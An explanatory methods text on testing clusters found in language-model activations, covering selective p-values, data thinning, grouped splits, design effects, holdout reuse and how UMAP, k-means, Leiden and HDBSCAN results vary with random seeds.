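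A small selective p-value is also evidence only against the specific null hypothesis tested. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that a valid comparison of two selected clusters does not automatically support a conclusion about the underlying groups. Chen and Gao's null hypothesis is that all points in both clusters share one mean. If answers range gradually from confident to doubtful, that hypothesis is false, and the test can correctly reject it even though there is no gap between the clusters.

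### Data thinning and data fission

Data thinning splits every observation into two parts, so that the researcher can sort by one part and test the other. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, give recipes for many distributions. For a normal value x with known variance σ², an even split works as follows. The researcher draws a random number z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/4, and computes

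x⁽¹⁾ = x/2 + z and x⁽²⁾ = x/2 − z

The shared x/2 contributes σ²/4 to the covariance of the two parts, and z contributes −σ²/4. The covariance is therefore zero, which for normal variables means the parts are independent. The researcher clusters the first parts, keeps each answer's cluster label, and compares the second parts between clusters.

In the one-dimensional example, the researcher would group the 100 values by whether their first part is above 0. The second parts then average 0 in both groups, apart from chance variation, and the t-statistic is usually between −2 and 2.

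Data fission is broader than thinning and can handle yes-or-no data, which thinning cannot. For normally distributed data, it splits x into x + τW and x − W/τ, where W is random noise with the same variance as x and the researcher chooses τ to set how much information each part keeps. For some other kinds of data, the two parts remain dependent, so the researcher has to test the second part conditional on the first. Neufeld and colleagues' review notes that this can be surprisingly difficult and that standard software can't do it.

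A plain split can achieve the same separation when the same units appear in both halves. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) deals with panel data, which follow the same units over time. In that setting, a split-sample test after clustering has the right error rate as long as the units' behaviour is stable. A language model researcher could do something similar by having the model answer each question twice, clustering the first answers and testing the second. A difference between the clusters would then show that the grouping reflects the questions and not just one random choice of words, though questions that vary gradually, without distinct clusters, would also pass the test.

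Thinning depends on adding noise with the right variance. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, object that this variance is the one within each true group, which the researcher can't estimate without first knowing the groups. They also calculated what happens when the researcher uses a wrong value, b². With τ = 1, the correlation between the two parts of a value is

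ρ = (σ² − b²) / (σ² + b²)

If the algorithm cuts a single group of n points into two halves, the t-statistic for the difference between the halves will average

ρ√n / √(π/2 − ρ²)

Without added noise, the two parts are identical, so ρ = 1. For n = 100, the formula gives an average t-statistic of 13, as in the plain split. Adding noise with the correct variance makes both ρ and the average t-statistic 0.

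Now suppose the data contain two real groups of 100 points each, with centres two standard deviations apart. The overall variance is then twice the variance within each group. If the researcher uses the overall variance and the algorithm wrongly cuts one group in half, ρ is −1/3 and the t-statistic averages −2.8. The test will falsely detect a difference between the halves about 79 per cent of the time. Smaller errors in the variance estimate matter more in larger samples. If the estimate is 10 per cent too high, the false positive rate is about 7 per cent with 100 points but 40 per cent with 2,000.

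This is consistent with Chen and Gao's simulations, in which thinning with the overall covariance gave only about 2 per cent false positives. Those data contained no real groups, so the overall covariance was the same as the within-group covariance. The danger arises when some clusters are real and others are not, which is probably usual in a study that reports 12 clusters.

Correlations between dimensions can also make thinning fail. Hivert and colleagues studied 454 blood cells of one type from one donor, in which they expected no groups. They thinned each of 500 genes separately, formed two clusters with k-means, and tested every gene. The false positive rate was 100 per cent, because a gene's second part still correlated with the first parts of other genes. When they clustered and tested each gene on its own, the rate was 5 per cent.

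Neurons' activations are also correlated, so a researcher would have to thin whole activation vectors using the full covariance matrix. For 4,096 neurons, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from 2,000 answers. Reducing the data to 20 principal components cuts this to 210 entries, but the researcher still needs the covariance within the true groups. Chen and Gao cite a proof that nobody can split a single multivariate normal observation into independent parts without knowing its covariance.

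### Do normal distributions suit activations?

Gao and colleagues treat each observation as a true mean plus normal noise. Researchers can record activations almost exactly, so in activation data "noise" has to mean the variation among answers of the same kind. The method therefore assumes that the activations for these answers are normally distributed, and there is no general reason why they should be.

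The assumption of normality clearly fails for SAE features, which are zero on most inputs. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe their feature activations as "sparse and heavy-tailed" and take logarithms before clustering. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) offers a test to use after clustering data with many zeros, but the test is for counts, such as the number of RNA molecules in a cell, and SAE activations are not counts. Principal components are often closer to normal because each one adds up many entries, but they can still be lopsided, for example if a few answers are much longer than the rest.

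How much departures from normality matter depends on the clustering method. Chen and Gao tried their test on simulated data with heavier tails than a normal distribution. It kept the right error rate after k-means but gave too many false positives after average linkage. When they replaced the lowest 5 per cent of entries with zeros, the false positive rate rose to at most 7.4 per cent. These departures were mild, and SAE features are much further from normal.

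A selective p-value is therefore most useful as a warning. If clusters look well separated but the selective p-value is 0.3, the researcher has little reason to believe in them. But a high p-value doesn't prove that the groups are absent. Chen and Gao also analysed samples from leukaemia patients. For two clusters that consisted mostly of different types of leukaemia, the main version of their test gave a p-value of 0.005, while a faster version gave 0.97.

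The researcher can also check the method on answers that should contain no groups, as Chen and Gao did with the birth-control reviews. In the invented study, these might be several hundred correct answers to questions about capital cities. If the test regularly finds significant clusters in random subsets of these answers, either the test's assumptions don't suit the model's activations or the answers are less uniform than they seemed.

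### Predicting something outside the activations

A plain split works well if the researcher compares the clusters on something other than the activations used to sort the answers. The researcher freezes the whole sorting rule (the projection, the cluster boundaries and the labels), applies it to new answers, and tests whether the clusters differ in a variable that was not used to build the rule. In the one-dimensional example, that variable could be a coin flip for each new value. About half the flips would be heads on each side of 0, so the test would correctly find no difference between the clusters.

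For the "doubt" cluster, the outside variable could be a label, the model's later behaviour or the effect of an intervention.

| Outside variable | What the researcher measures | Expected result if the cluster has nothing to do with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Label added afterwards | Whether each new answer is wrong, according to the quiz's answer key | The same share of wrong answers inside and outside the cluster |
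| Behaviour | Whether the model changes its answer when asked if it is sure | The same rate of changes inside and outside |
| Intervention | How often the model hedges on new questions after the researcher adds the "doubt" direction to its activations | No more hedging than after adding the directions of the other 11 clusters |

For the intervention, the researcher uses the discovery data to calculate the "doubt" direction, which is the cluster's average activation minus the average activation across all answers.

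Suppose the model gets 500 of 2,000 new questions wrong and the frozen rule puts 150 answers in the "doubt" cluster. If the cluster has no relation to mistakes, about 38 of the 150 will be wrong, and 95 per cent of the time the number will be between 28 and 47. If 50 are wrong, the one-sided p-value is about 0.01. This time it has its usual meaning, because the researcher had already fixed the cluster and the prediction.

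The variable has to be measured independently of the clusters. People who label the new answers shouldn't know which cluster each one belongs to. A language model that labels answers for "doubt" based on their wording might only detect the phrase "I think", which may also be why those answers were clustered together.

Passing such a test still doesn't show that the answers form a separate group. Suppose the risk of a mistake rises steadily along some direction in activation space. Any cut across that direction will then predict mistakes, even a cut through a single normal distribution. To support the stronger claim, the researcher could give each new answer a continuous score for its position along the "doubt" direction, then compare answers with similar scores. If those inside the cluster are still wrong more often, cluster membership helps predict mistakes in a way that the score alone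 does not.

### Clustering first and comparing labels later

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested clusters in this way. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually look for one circuit per task. Rai and colleagues suspected that a model may handle examples of the same task in different ways, so they grouped the examples before looking for circuits.

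For each example, the researchers estimated how much every connection contributed to the model's output and marked the most important ones. They reduced these patterns to 20 dimensions with PCA and clustered them with k-means, without telling the algorithm which task each example came from. One data set for GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, mixed two tasks: working out which person in a sentence receives an object, and continuing a repeated sequence. The algorithm found seven clusters, and each contained examples from only one task.

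They then found a circuit for each cluster and tested it on held-out examples by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remained. Circuits from the sequence clusters worked well on sequences but barely worked on nearly all the sentences about people, and the reverse was true of the other circuits. When they instead divided the examples at random into the same number of groups, the resulting circuits worked on both tasks, so splitting the data could not by itself explain the pattern.

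Rai and colleagues tried every circuit on every held-out example, so they never had to assign the new examples to clusters. This avoids the problem Gao and colleagues described, but it leaves open how to assign new examples.

The results were weaker within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In seven of the pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant, which suggests that the model handles them differently. The clusters largely separated the variants in all seven, and the circuits showed a clear division in four, while random groups showed a division in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. In these experiments, they also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, so the analysis used some information from the labels.

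Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also group prompts by their SAE features and compare the groups with the prompts' known languages. Their method matched the languages more reliably than standard clustering methods. They then look for features that are more active in one group than in the others, using a rank-sum test and a correction for multiple comparisons. This is sound when the groups are languages, because the language labels don't come from the activations. If a researcher used clusters of the same activations as the groups, the p-values would be far too small, even after the correction.

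### Clustering the second half anew

A researcher can also test whether the clustering repeats across samples. They run the algorithm afresh on the second half of the data and compare the new clusters with those that the frozen rule from the first half would assign. Robert Tibshirani and Guenther Walther proposed a measure of this agreement, called prediction strength, in 2005. For each new cluster, the researcher calculates the share of its pairs of points that the frozen rule also puts in the same cluster. Prediction strength is the lowest of these shares. A common guideline is to accept a number of clusters if prediction strength is at least 0.8 or 0.9.

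In the invented study, the researcher would cluster the 2,000 new answers with the same settings. Suppose one new cluster contains 130 answers, many of them hedged, and the frozen rule assigns 104 to "doubt" and scatters the rest. The new clustering and the frozen rule then agree on 80 per cent of the answers in this cluster but only 64 per cent of the pairs. Since prediction strength is the figure for the worst cluster alone, the researcher should report the figure for every cluster. They should also decide in advance how to count the answers that HDBSCAN marks as noise, and keep the same UMAP seed so that only the data change.

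Prediction strength is good at detecting arbitrary splits of round noise. In two dimensions, k-means with k = 2 splits a round cloud in a different direction each time, and the expected prediction strength is only about 0.67. But prediction strength can be high even when there are no real groups. In the one-dimensional example, both halves of the data give a boundary near 0. With 1,000 values in each half, prediction strength averages about 0.91, which would pass either guideline. Activations that vary mostly along one direction could give the same result, so the researcher also needs to know how high prediction strength would be for a single elongated cloud with the same shape as the data.

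## What makes discovery and validation data independent

All the tests on held-out data described so far need new inputs whose chance variation is unrelated to that of the discovery data. Two sets of prompts are independent if someone who knows the source of the prompts can't predict one set any better after seeing the other. Drawing new questions at random from a large collection usually achieves this, but randomly splitting an existing table of activations often doesn't, because related rows can end up in both sets.

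Suppose the researcher in the coin-flip example paraphrases each of the 100 discovery prompts instead of collecting new ones, and gives each paraphrase the label of its original. The search has turned up a neuron that correlates with the labels at 0.37 by chance. If this neuron's values on the originals and the paraphrases correlate at 0.8, the noise in the two measurements also correlates at 0.8. The neuron's correlation with the labels on the paraphrases will then average 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.30. This gives a p-value of about 0.003, although the labels are still coin flips.

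### Related rows on both sides of a split

Activations can be related in many ways. Tokens from one document share a subject and an author, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Prompts made from one template share most of their words, paraphrases and translations share their meaning, and text from the web contains many near-copies. If observations depend on one another, so do the subsamples made by splitting them, which *Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) lists among the drawbacks of sample splitting.

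He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, measured the effect of such a leak. They studied the matrix that a language model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row per token, and they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to tell from a row whether its token belongs to a category such as animals. They first split the rows at random, two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. But a vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space in front, so 37 per cent of the category members in the test set had a variant of the same word in the training set.

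When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the data split, the median accuracy across 35 categories fell only slightly, from 0.874 to 0.841, where 0.5 is chance. One category, nouns for relations, fell to 0.500. It had 24 tokens from only 14 words, and its earlier above-chance accuracy had come entirely from having variants of the same word on both sides.

Leakage between training and test data can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of prompts that differed in whether a passage contradicted what the model had learned. With a random split of rows, a probe at layer 8 was right only 24 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Many test prompts had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label, so the probe tended to misclassify them. When Yen kept both prompts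 of each pair on the same side of the split, accuracy rose to 56 per cent.

Discovery and validation data should be split by the largest source that rows share. If twenty quiz questions come from one article, all twenty should go on the same side of the split, along with every token of their answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) followed this rule when studying how language models represent the language of a text. They randomly assigned 3,750 of their 7,500 mathematics problems to fitting and the other 3,750 to evaluation, keeping all eleven language versions of each problem together.

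Rows can share two sources at once. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, the researchers gave a model a prompt with ten candidate words, added a vector for some concept to the activation at one of them, and asked the model which word they had altered. Each trial combined a concept with a group of ten words. To find a direction that separates trials where the model named a position from trials where it answered "none", they used half the concepts with half the word groups. They then tested the direction on the remaining concepts with the remaining groups. This leaves out the mixed combinations, which are half of all possible trials, but no concept or word group appears in both sets.

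### How many independent prompts there are

A grouped split prevents leaks, but related prompts within the held-out set still carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose the set contains n prompts in groups of m, and the quantity of interest has variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two prompts in the same group. The sum over one group has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², since each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ². The variance of the average over all n prompts is therefore

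(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor on the right is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise average.

With 50 templates, 20 fillings of each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. If the model answers 25 per cent of them wrongly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 8.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 1,000 independent prompts. Adding templates reduces the margin much more than adding fillings, because even an unlimited number of fillings of the same 50 templates would provide only as much information as 100 independent prompts.

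| Templates | Fillings of each | Prompts | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 98 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests and finds that a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 25 reduces the effective sample size to 29 per cent of the nominal one. Repeated answers to the same prompt cause the same problem. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating each row as independent in one of its measurements would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers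 to base sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than the number of responses.

The researcher can estimate ρ from the discovery data as the share of total variance that lies between groups. Each quantity needs its own estimate, since a template may strongly affect one neuron and barely affect another. The formula applies only to averages over all prompts. If the researcher instead compares two kinds of filling and each template contains both, the template's own effect cancels out of the difference, and a high correlation makes the comparison more precise.

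The cluster bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of ρ. It repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Punglia and colleagues resampled 250 problems, keeping all eleven languages for each problem together. The correction can make little difference when groups are small. Yen had 67 cases of one kind from 63 people's biographies, and resampling people instead of individual claims changed one interval only from 0.863–0.940 to 0.866–0.939.

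### Leaks through preparation, choices and labels

Even when a researcher splits the prompts correctly, preparing the data before the split can leak information between the discovery and validation sets. Subtracting the average, rescaling each column, running PCA and fitting UMAP all use the activations but not the labels, so many researchers do them on the whole data set before splitting it. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) quotes a standard textbook that calls this kind of initial step safe. Moscovich and Rosset also reviewed 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation and found that seven had prepared the full data set first.

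Moscovich and Rosset show that using the held-out cases to prepare the data can bias the result in either direction, because those cases then no longer resemble cases that arrive later. PCA gives an extreme example. With 2,000 answers in 4,096 dimensions, PCA finds at most 1,999 components, which together rebuild every answer exactly. If a researcher fits PCA to all the answers and keeps every component, the reconstruction error on the "held-out" half will be zero. A new answer would usually lie partly outside the space these components span and have a larger error.

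The size of the bias depends on the data and the method. Subtracting the average of 2,000 answers instead of 1,000 usually changes very little, and Moscovich and Rosset say that the practical effect in different fields needs more research. Researchers can easily avoid the leak by fitting every step on the discovery data and applying it unchanged to the held-out data. For UMAP, this means placing the new answers in the existing layout rather than computing a joint layout for old and new answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes this procedure for rescaling. The researchers calculated the scale from the training data alone and saved it with each probe for use on other data sets.

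Analysis choices can also leak information from the held-out data. If a researcher tries four layers and five minimum cluster sizes, then keeps the combination that works best on the held-out answers, they have used those answers to choose among 20 candidates. The best score is then inflated, just as a score on the discovery data would be. Moving a threshold slightly after seeing which held-out answers fall just below it inflates the score in the same way.

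Labels can also make the two halves dependent, though less obviously. If the person who names the "doubt" cluster has read answers from both halves, they may choose a definition of doubt that happens to suit the held-out answers, for example by counting "as far as I know" but not "roughly". The definition and any instructions for a language model that does the labelling should come from the discovery data alone.

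### Discovery, selection and confirmation

Researchers who need to compare several settings can divide the data into three parts. They search for patterns in the discovery set, compare settings on the selection set, and use the confirmation set once, after all their choices are final. Machine learning papers usually call these the training, validation and test sets. A result "on validation data" in such a paper may therefore come from the data the researchers used to choose their settings.

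The introspection study used this division to look for attention heads (the separate units that make up attention in each layer) that affect whether the model reports a change. The researchers divided 300 concepts into 100 each for training, validation and test, and chose the layer and the strength of the added vector on a separate calibration set. Each of the four sets had its own 30 groups of candidate words, with no words in common.

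In one study, researchers searched for attention heads on the training set and compared group sizes from 1 to 64 on the validation set. They chose 32, the smallest size at which the selected heads had a clearly larger effect than random heads in all three models. On the test set, the selected heads again changed how often the models reported a position.

However, the researchers had picked the 300 test concepts because the models located them most accurately on the calibration words. The average test accuracy, 44 to 66 per cent across the three models, is therefore a fair estimate for concepts that passed this screening but probably too high for words in general.

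Punglia and colleagues had no confirmation set for one of their results. They tried 37 ways of editing a model's activations to improve its mathematics without making it switch languages. Only three raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language, and the best raised it from 62.6 to 64.2 per cent. They chose and measured this edit on the same 250 problems, so the winner's curse applies to the 1.6-point gain, and they acknowledge that the gain needs to be confirmed on held-out data.

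### Why held-out data wear out

A confirmation set is fully independent of the analysis only the first time it is used. If a researcher gets a disappointing result, changes the cluster rule and tests again on the same set, the new rule depends partly on that result. After many rounds, the confirmation set has become a second discovery set, even if the researcher never fitted anything to it directly.

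Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated the reuse of held-out data with random labels. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in size. They combined 500 of these attributes into a classifier and tested it on the same held-out cases. It appeared to be right more than 63 per cent of the time, although no classifier can be expected to do better than 50 per cent on random labels.

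The figure comes from adding up many small chance correlations. About 500 attributes pass both checks by chance, and their correlations with the held-out labels average about 0.0152 in absolute value. The classifier's sum is therefore shifted towards the correct label by an average of 500 × 0.0152, or about 7.6, with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22.4. This shift is 0.34 standard deviations, so the classifier labels 63 per cent of the cases correctly.

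Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, in which the researcher never sees the held-out data and sends each hypothesis to a program called Thresholdout. The program calculates the hypothesis's average score on the training set and on the held-out set. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering after returning a fixed number of held-out scores. In the simulation, this kept the reported accuracy close to 50 per cent.

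The number of hypotheses the program can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that overfit can grow only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this as a limit of the method. The cases must also be independent draws from one source, so related prompts would weaken the guarantee. To check 100 hypotheses to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one, the formula in the proof requires about 5.5 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation, and the method worked, but the proof does not cover those settings.

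Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on one test set of 50,000 cases, yet the best models still did well on newly collected data. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models were generally less accurate on the new sets, but those that did better on the old set also did better on the new one.

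The two papers suggest that benchmarks get some protection from having many classes and from the similarity of the models tested on them. A researcher who checks many unrelated yes-or-no patterns on 300 prompts has neither protection. The simplest solution is usually to draw new prompts for each confirmation and report how many sets they have already used.

### New prompts, a new source or a new task

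Independent data can still closely resemble the discovery data, and how far a result generalises depends on what was new in the test. If the researcher in the invented study draws another 2,000 questions from the same quiz collection and the "doubt" cluster again predicts mistakes, the relation was probably not an accident of the first sample, and the result supports a claim about questions from that collection. As with the song-title neuron in BERT, repeating the result on data from the same source doesn't establish what the cluster reflects.

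*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives an example from research on whether models recognise that they are being tested. A classifier given only which words occurred in each prompt separated the two classes of held-out prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. (The AUC is the probability that a random case from one class scores higher than a random case from the other, so 0.5 is chance.) Any direction in activation space that tracks the format of the prompts would score well on such data, even with no leak between the discovery and validation halves.

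Held-out prompts can still share answer words with the prompts used for discovery. In another experiment, He and colleagues chose eight features using half of their prompts and tested them on the other half. They point out that both halves used the same answer words, so the test doesn't cover new ones.

Data from a new source, such as a different quiz publisher or questions people have put to a chatbot, provide a harder test than held-out data from the original source. Punglia and colleagues used a second collection of 250 simpler problems. For each pair of languages, they measured how much of the change in a problem's activation after translation lay in ten directions they had fitted on the first collection. This share was lowest at the middle layers, where it was 42 to 59 per cent for held-out problems from the first collection, depending on the model, and 24 to 45 per cent for the second.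 The dip appeared at similar depths in both collections, so the general pattern held for the new problems, although the share was smaller.

The new source may not be the only reason for the drop. Punglia and colleagues fitted the directions on 3,750 problems for the first test and on all 7,500 for the second, and they warn that the two levels are not directly comparable. The first collection was also machine-translated, while professionals translated the second. Passing a test on new data also doesn't rule out other explanations. For two of the four models, ten directions from ordinary PCA, which used no information about language, captured slightly more of the change in the second collection.

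Without testing on a new source, a researcher has to assume that other sources are like the original in the relevant way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes this point about harmful answers. Suppose a model gives them only in response to one kind of prompt, which is very rare in the test collection but common among real users. The model could give no harmful answers in the test and still give them to most of its users. Similarly, a cluster that tracks mistakes in quiz questions could be useless for medical questions. Success on one new source is encouraging, but the independent units for a claim about text in general are the sources, so 250 problems from one new collection count as a single unit.

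The claim that a model "represents doubt" is broader, since it should also hold when the model summarises a report or writes code. Testing it requires applying the frozen cluster rule or direction to a new task. Yen ran this test on the probes for contradictions between a passage and a model's knowledge, using the task of splitting a biography into separate factual claims. Yen had altered a year in each biography, and the model sometimes copied the altered year and sometimes restored the true one.

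On held-out prompts from the original task, the probe at layer 20 was more accurate than the one at layer 28 (88 per cent against 82). On the biographies, however, the layer 28 probe was better at telling restored years from copied ones, with an AUC of 0.98 against 0.63. Accuracy on the original task therefore did not predict which of the two layers would transfer better. Even the AUC of 0.98 calls for caution, because random directions at layer 28 had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91. After Yen corrected for the number of layers, only layer 28 beat random directions, and only with two of the three ways of drawing them.

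If a pattern also holds on a new task, the researcher can defend a broader description of it, provided simpler explanations fail. The narrower claim about quiz questions can still be true if the pattern doesn't hold there. All three kinds of test concern one trained model, so a claim about language models in general also needs replication in other models.

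## How random seeds change UMAP projections and clusters

The 12 clusters in the invented study can change with the UMAP seed, even if the researcher keeps the same 2,000 answers, activations and other settings. After only one run, the researcher doesn't know whether the "doubt" cluster would appear in a second run.

### UMAP step by step

UMAP works in two phases (McInnes, Healy and Melville, *UMAP*, 2018). It first builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space. It then searches for a low-dimensional layout in which linked points lie close together.

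For the graph, the analyst sets the number of neighbours k, often 15. UMAP gives the link from point i to a neighbour j at distance d_ij the weight

w_ij = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, which therefore always gets a weight of 1. UMAP sets σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, or about 3.9 for k = 15, so points in sparse regions get as much total weight as points in crowded ones. The weights from i to j and from j to i can differ, so UMAP combines them as w_ij + w_ji − w_ij·w_ji. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6.

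The search for neighbours can introduce randomness. Comparing every pair of points takes too long for large data sets, so UMAP usually runs an approximate search that starts from random guesses and improves them. The search can miss some true neighbours, and which ones it misses can vary between runs.

UMAP then gives every point a starting position. By default, it calculates these positions from the graph with a spectral method, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links. This step involves very little chance. If the analyst chooses random starting positions instead, the seed determines all of them.

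UMAP then adjusts the layout. Write v_ij for the combined weight of a link and D_ij for the distance between the two points in the layout. UMAP converts this distance into a closeness between 0 and 1,

q_ij = 1 / (1 + a·D_ij^(2b))

where a and b depend on how tightly the analyst allows points to be packed. The aim is to make q_ij match v_ij by minimising

−Σ [ v_ij log q_ij + (1 − v_ij) log(1 − q_ij) ]

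over all pairs. The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart.

The 2,000 answers form 1,999,000 pairs, nearly all of them unlinked, so UMAP estimates the second term from a sample. It goes through the links and pulls the two ends of each one together. After each pull, it picks other points at random, usually five, and pushes one end of the link away from them. It makes a few hundred passes through the links, with smaller and smaller steps.

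Most of the randomness comes from these picks, which number in the millions even for 2,000 answers. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *ibUMAP* that each move takes effect immediately, so every later move starts from changed positions. One different pick early in a run can therefore affect much of the layout.

Thread timing can also change a UMAP projection, even when the seed is fixed. To save time, UMAP can let several threads move points in the same layout at once, and the order in which they do so depends on what else the processor is doing.

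### The effect of the starting layout

In 2021, Kobak and Linderman tested how starting positions affect UMAP's output in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*. They sampled 7,000 points from a circle, added slight noise, and ran UMAP with its default settings. It recovered the circle when it started from a spectral layout, but produced a tangled shape with several breaks when it started from random positions. UMAP's attraction step only pulls close neighbours together, so it does little to rearrange parts that start far from where they belong.

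Kobak and Linderman then reanalysed three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells each. An earlier study of these cells had concluded that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better and gives more consistent layouts than t-SNE, an older, similar method. But that study had started UMAP from a spectral layout and t-SNE from random positions. Kobak and Linderman ran both methods from both kinds of start. They correlated the distances between cells before and after projection, and the positions of the same cells in layouts of a subsample and of the full data.

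| Method and starting layout | Distances before and after projection | Positions in subsample and full data |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |

UMAP's apparent advantage came from its starting layout. In one data set, UMAP with a random start split the T cells, a type of immune cell, across separate parts of the plot.

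With default settings, runs with different seeds begin from nearly the same spectral layout, which limits what a researcher can conclude when they agree. If the "doubt" cluster lies next to a cluster of refusals in every run, the runs would probably agree on this even if the later steps had no influence on which clusters are neighbours. To test the arrangement, the researcher would have to change the starting layout as well as the seed. Distances between clusters deserve little weight in any case, since the correlation was only 0.30 in one data set even from the spectral start.

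### Where k-means, Leiden and HDBSCAN vary

The result of k-means depends on where its centres start. Suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high, with k = 2. If the centres start at the two left-hand corners, k-means puts the top two points in one cluster and the bottom two in the other. The centres move to the middle of the top and bottom edges, no point changes cluster, and the algorithm stops. The squared distances from the points to their centres then add up to 16. Grouping the points into a left pair and a right pair would reduce the total to 1, but k-means can't reach that grouping from these starting centres.

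Such a dead end is called a local optimum. If k-means starts from two of the four corners chosen at random, it reaches this one a third of the time. A common variant, k-means++, favours starting centres that are far apart, which reduces the risk to 1 in 34. Analysts also often run k-means from several starts and keep the result with the lowest total. Ten random starts would all fail only about once in 59,000 times. Activations are harder to cluster consistently, because many different clusterings can have almost the same total, so the best of ten starts may differ from the best of another ten.

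Leiden clusters the points in a graph of neighbours, such as the one UMAP builds. It starts with every point in its own cluster, visits the points in random order, and moves each one to the neighbouring cluster that most improves a score. The usual score, modularity, is higher when clusters have more internal links than chance would produce. Leiden then refines the clusters, making some more random choices, merges each cluster into a single point, and repeats the process.

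The order in which Leiden visits the points matters most when several clusterings are equally good. If nine points form a ring, each linked to the next, modularity is highest for three groups of three adjacent points. There are three such groupings with the same score, so the seed, which sets the order, determines which one Leiden finds.

HDBSCAN's clusters change between seeds mainly because the UMAP projection changes. HDBSCAN joins the points into a tree whose links are longer in sparse regions, then removes the links from longest to shortest, splitting the data into smaller groups. It ignores groups below the minimum cluster size and, in its usual setting, keeps those that persist over the widest range of densities. A few points between two dense regions can join them into one cluster, and a group of exactly the minimum size disappears if it loses a single point, so the number of clusters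 can change even when UMAP moves only a few points.

### The adjusted Rand index

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 5 in one run may be cluster 9 in the next. Researchers therefore compare clusterings by looking at pairs of points. The Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree, either by putting both points in the same cluster or by separating them. Two unrelated clusterings also agree on many pairs by chance. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

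ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings and close to 0 for random ones, according to the manual page for *adjusted_rand_score* in the Python library scikit-learn. It can fall as low as −0.5 when two clusterings disagree more than expected by chance.

Suppose the first run divides ten answers into two clusters of five. In the second run, one answer switches to the other cluster, so the clusters have four and six answers. The ten answers form 45 pairs.

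| Pairs of answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Together in both runs | 16 |
| Apart in both runs | 20 |
| Together in one run only | 9 |

The Rand index is 36/45, or 0.80. If the clusters kept their sizes but had random members, the expected Rand index would be 0.504. The ARI is therefore (0.80 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.60. Moving one answer in ten reduced the ARI by 0.40, so an ARI of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the answers stayed in place. For two of the three equally good ways to cut the ring, the ARI is 0.11.

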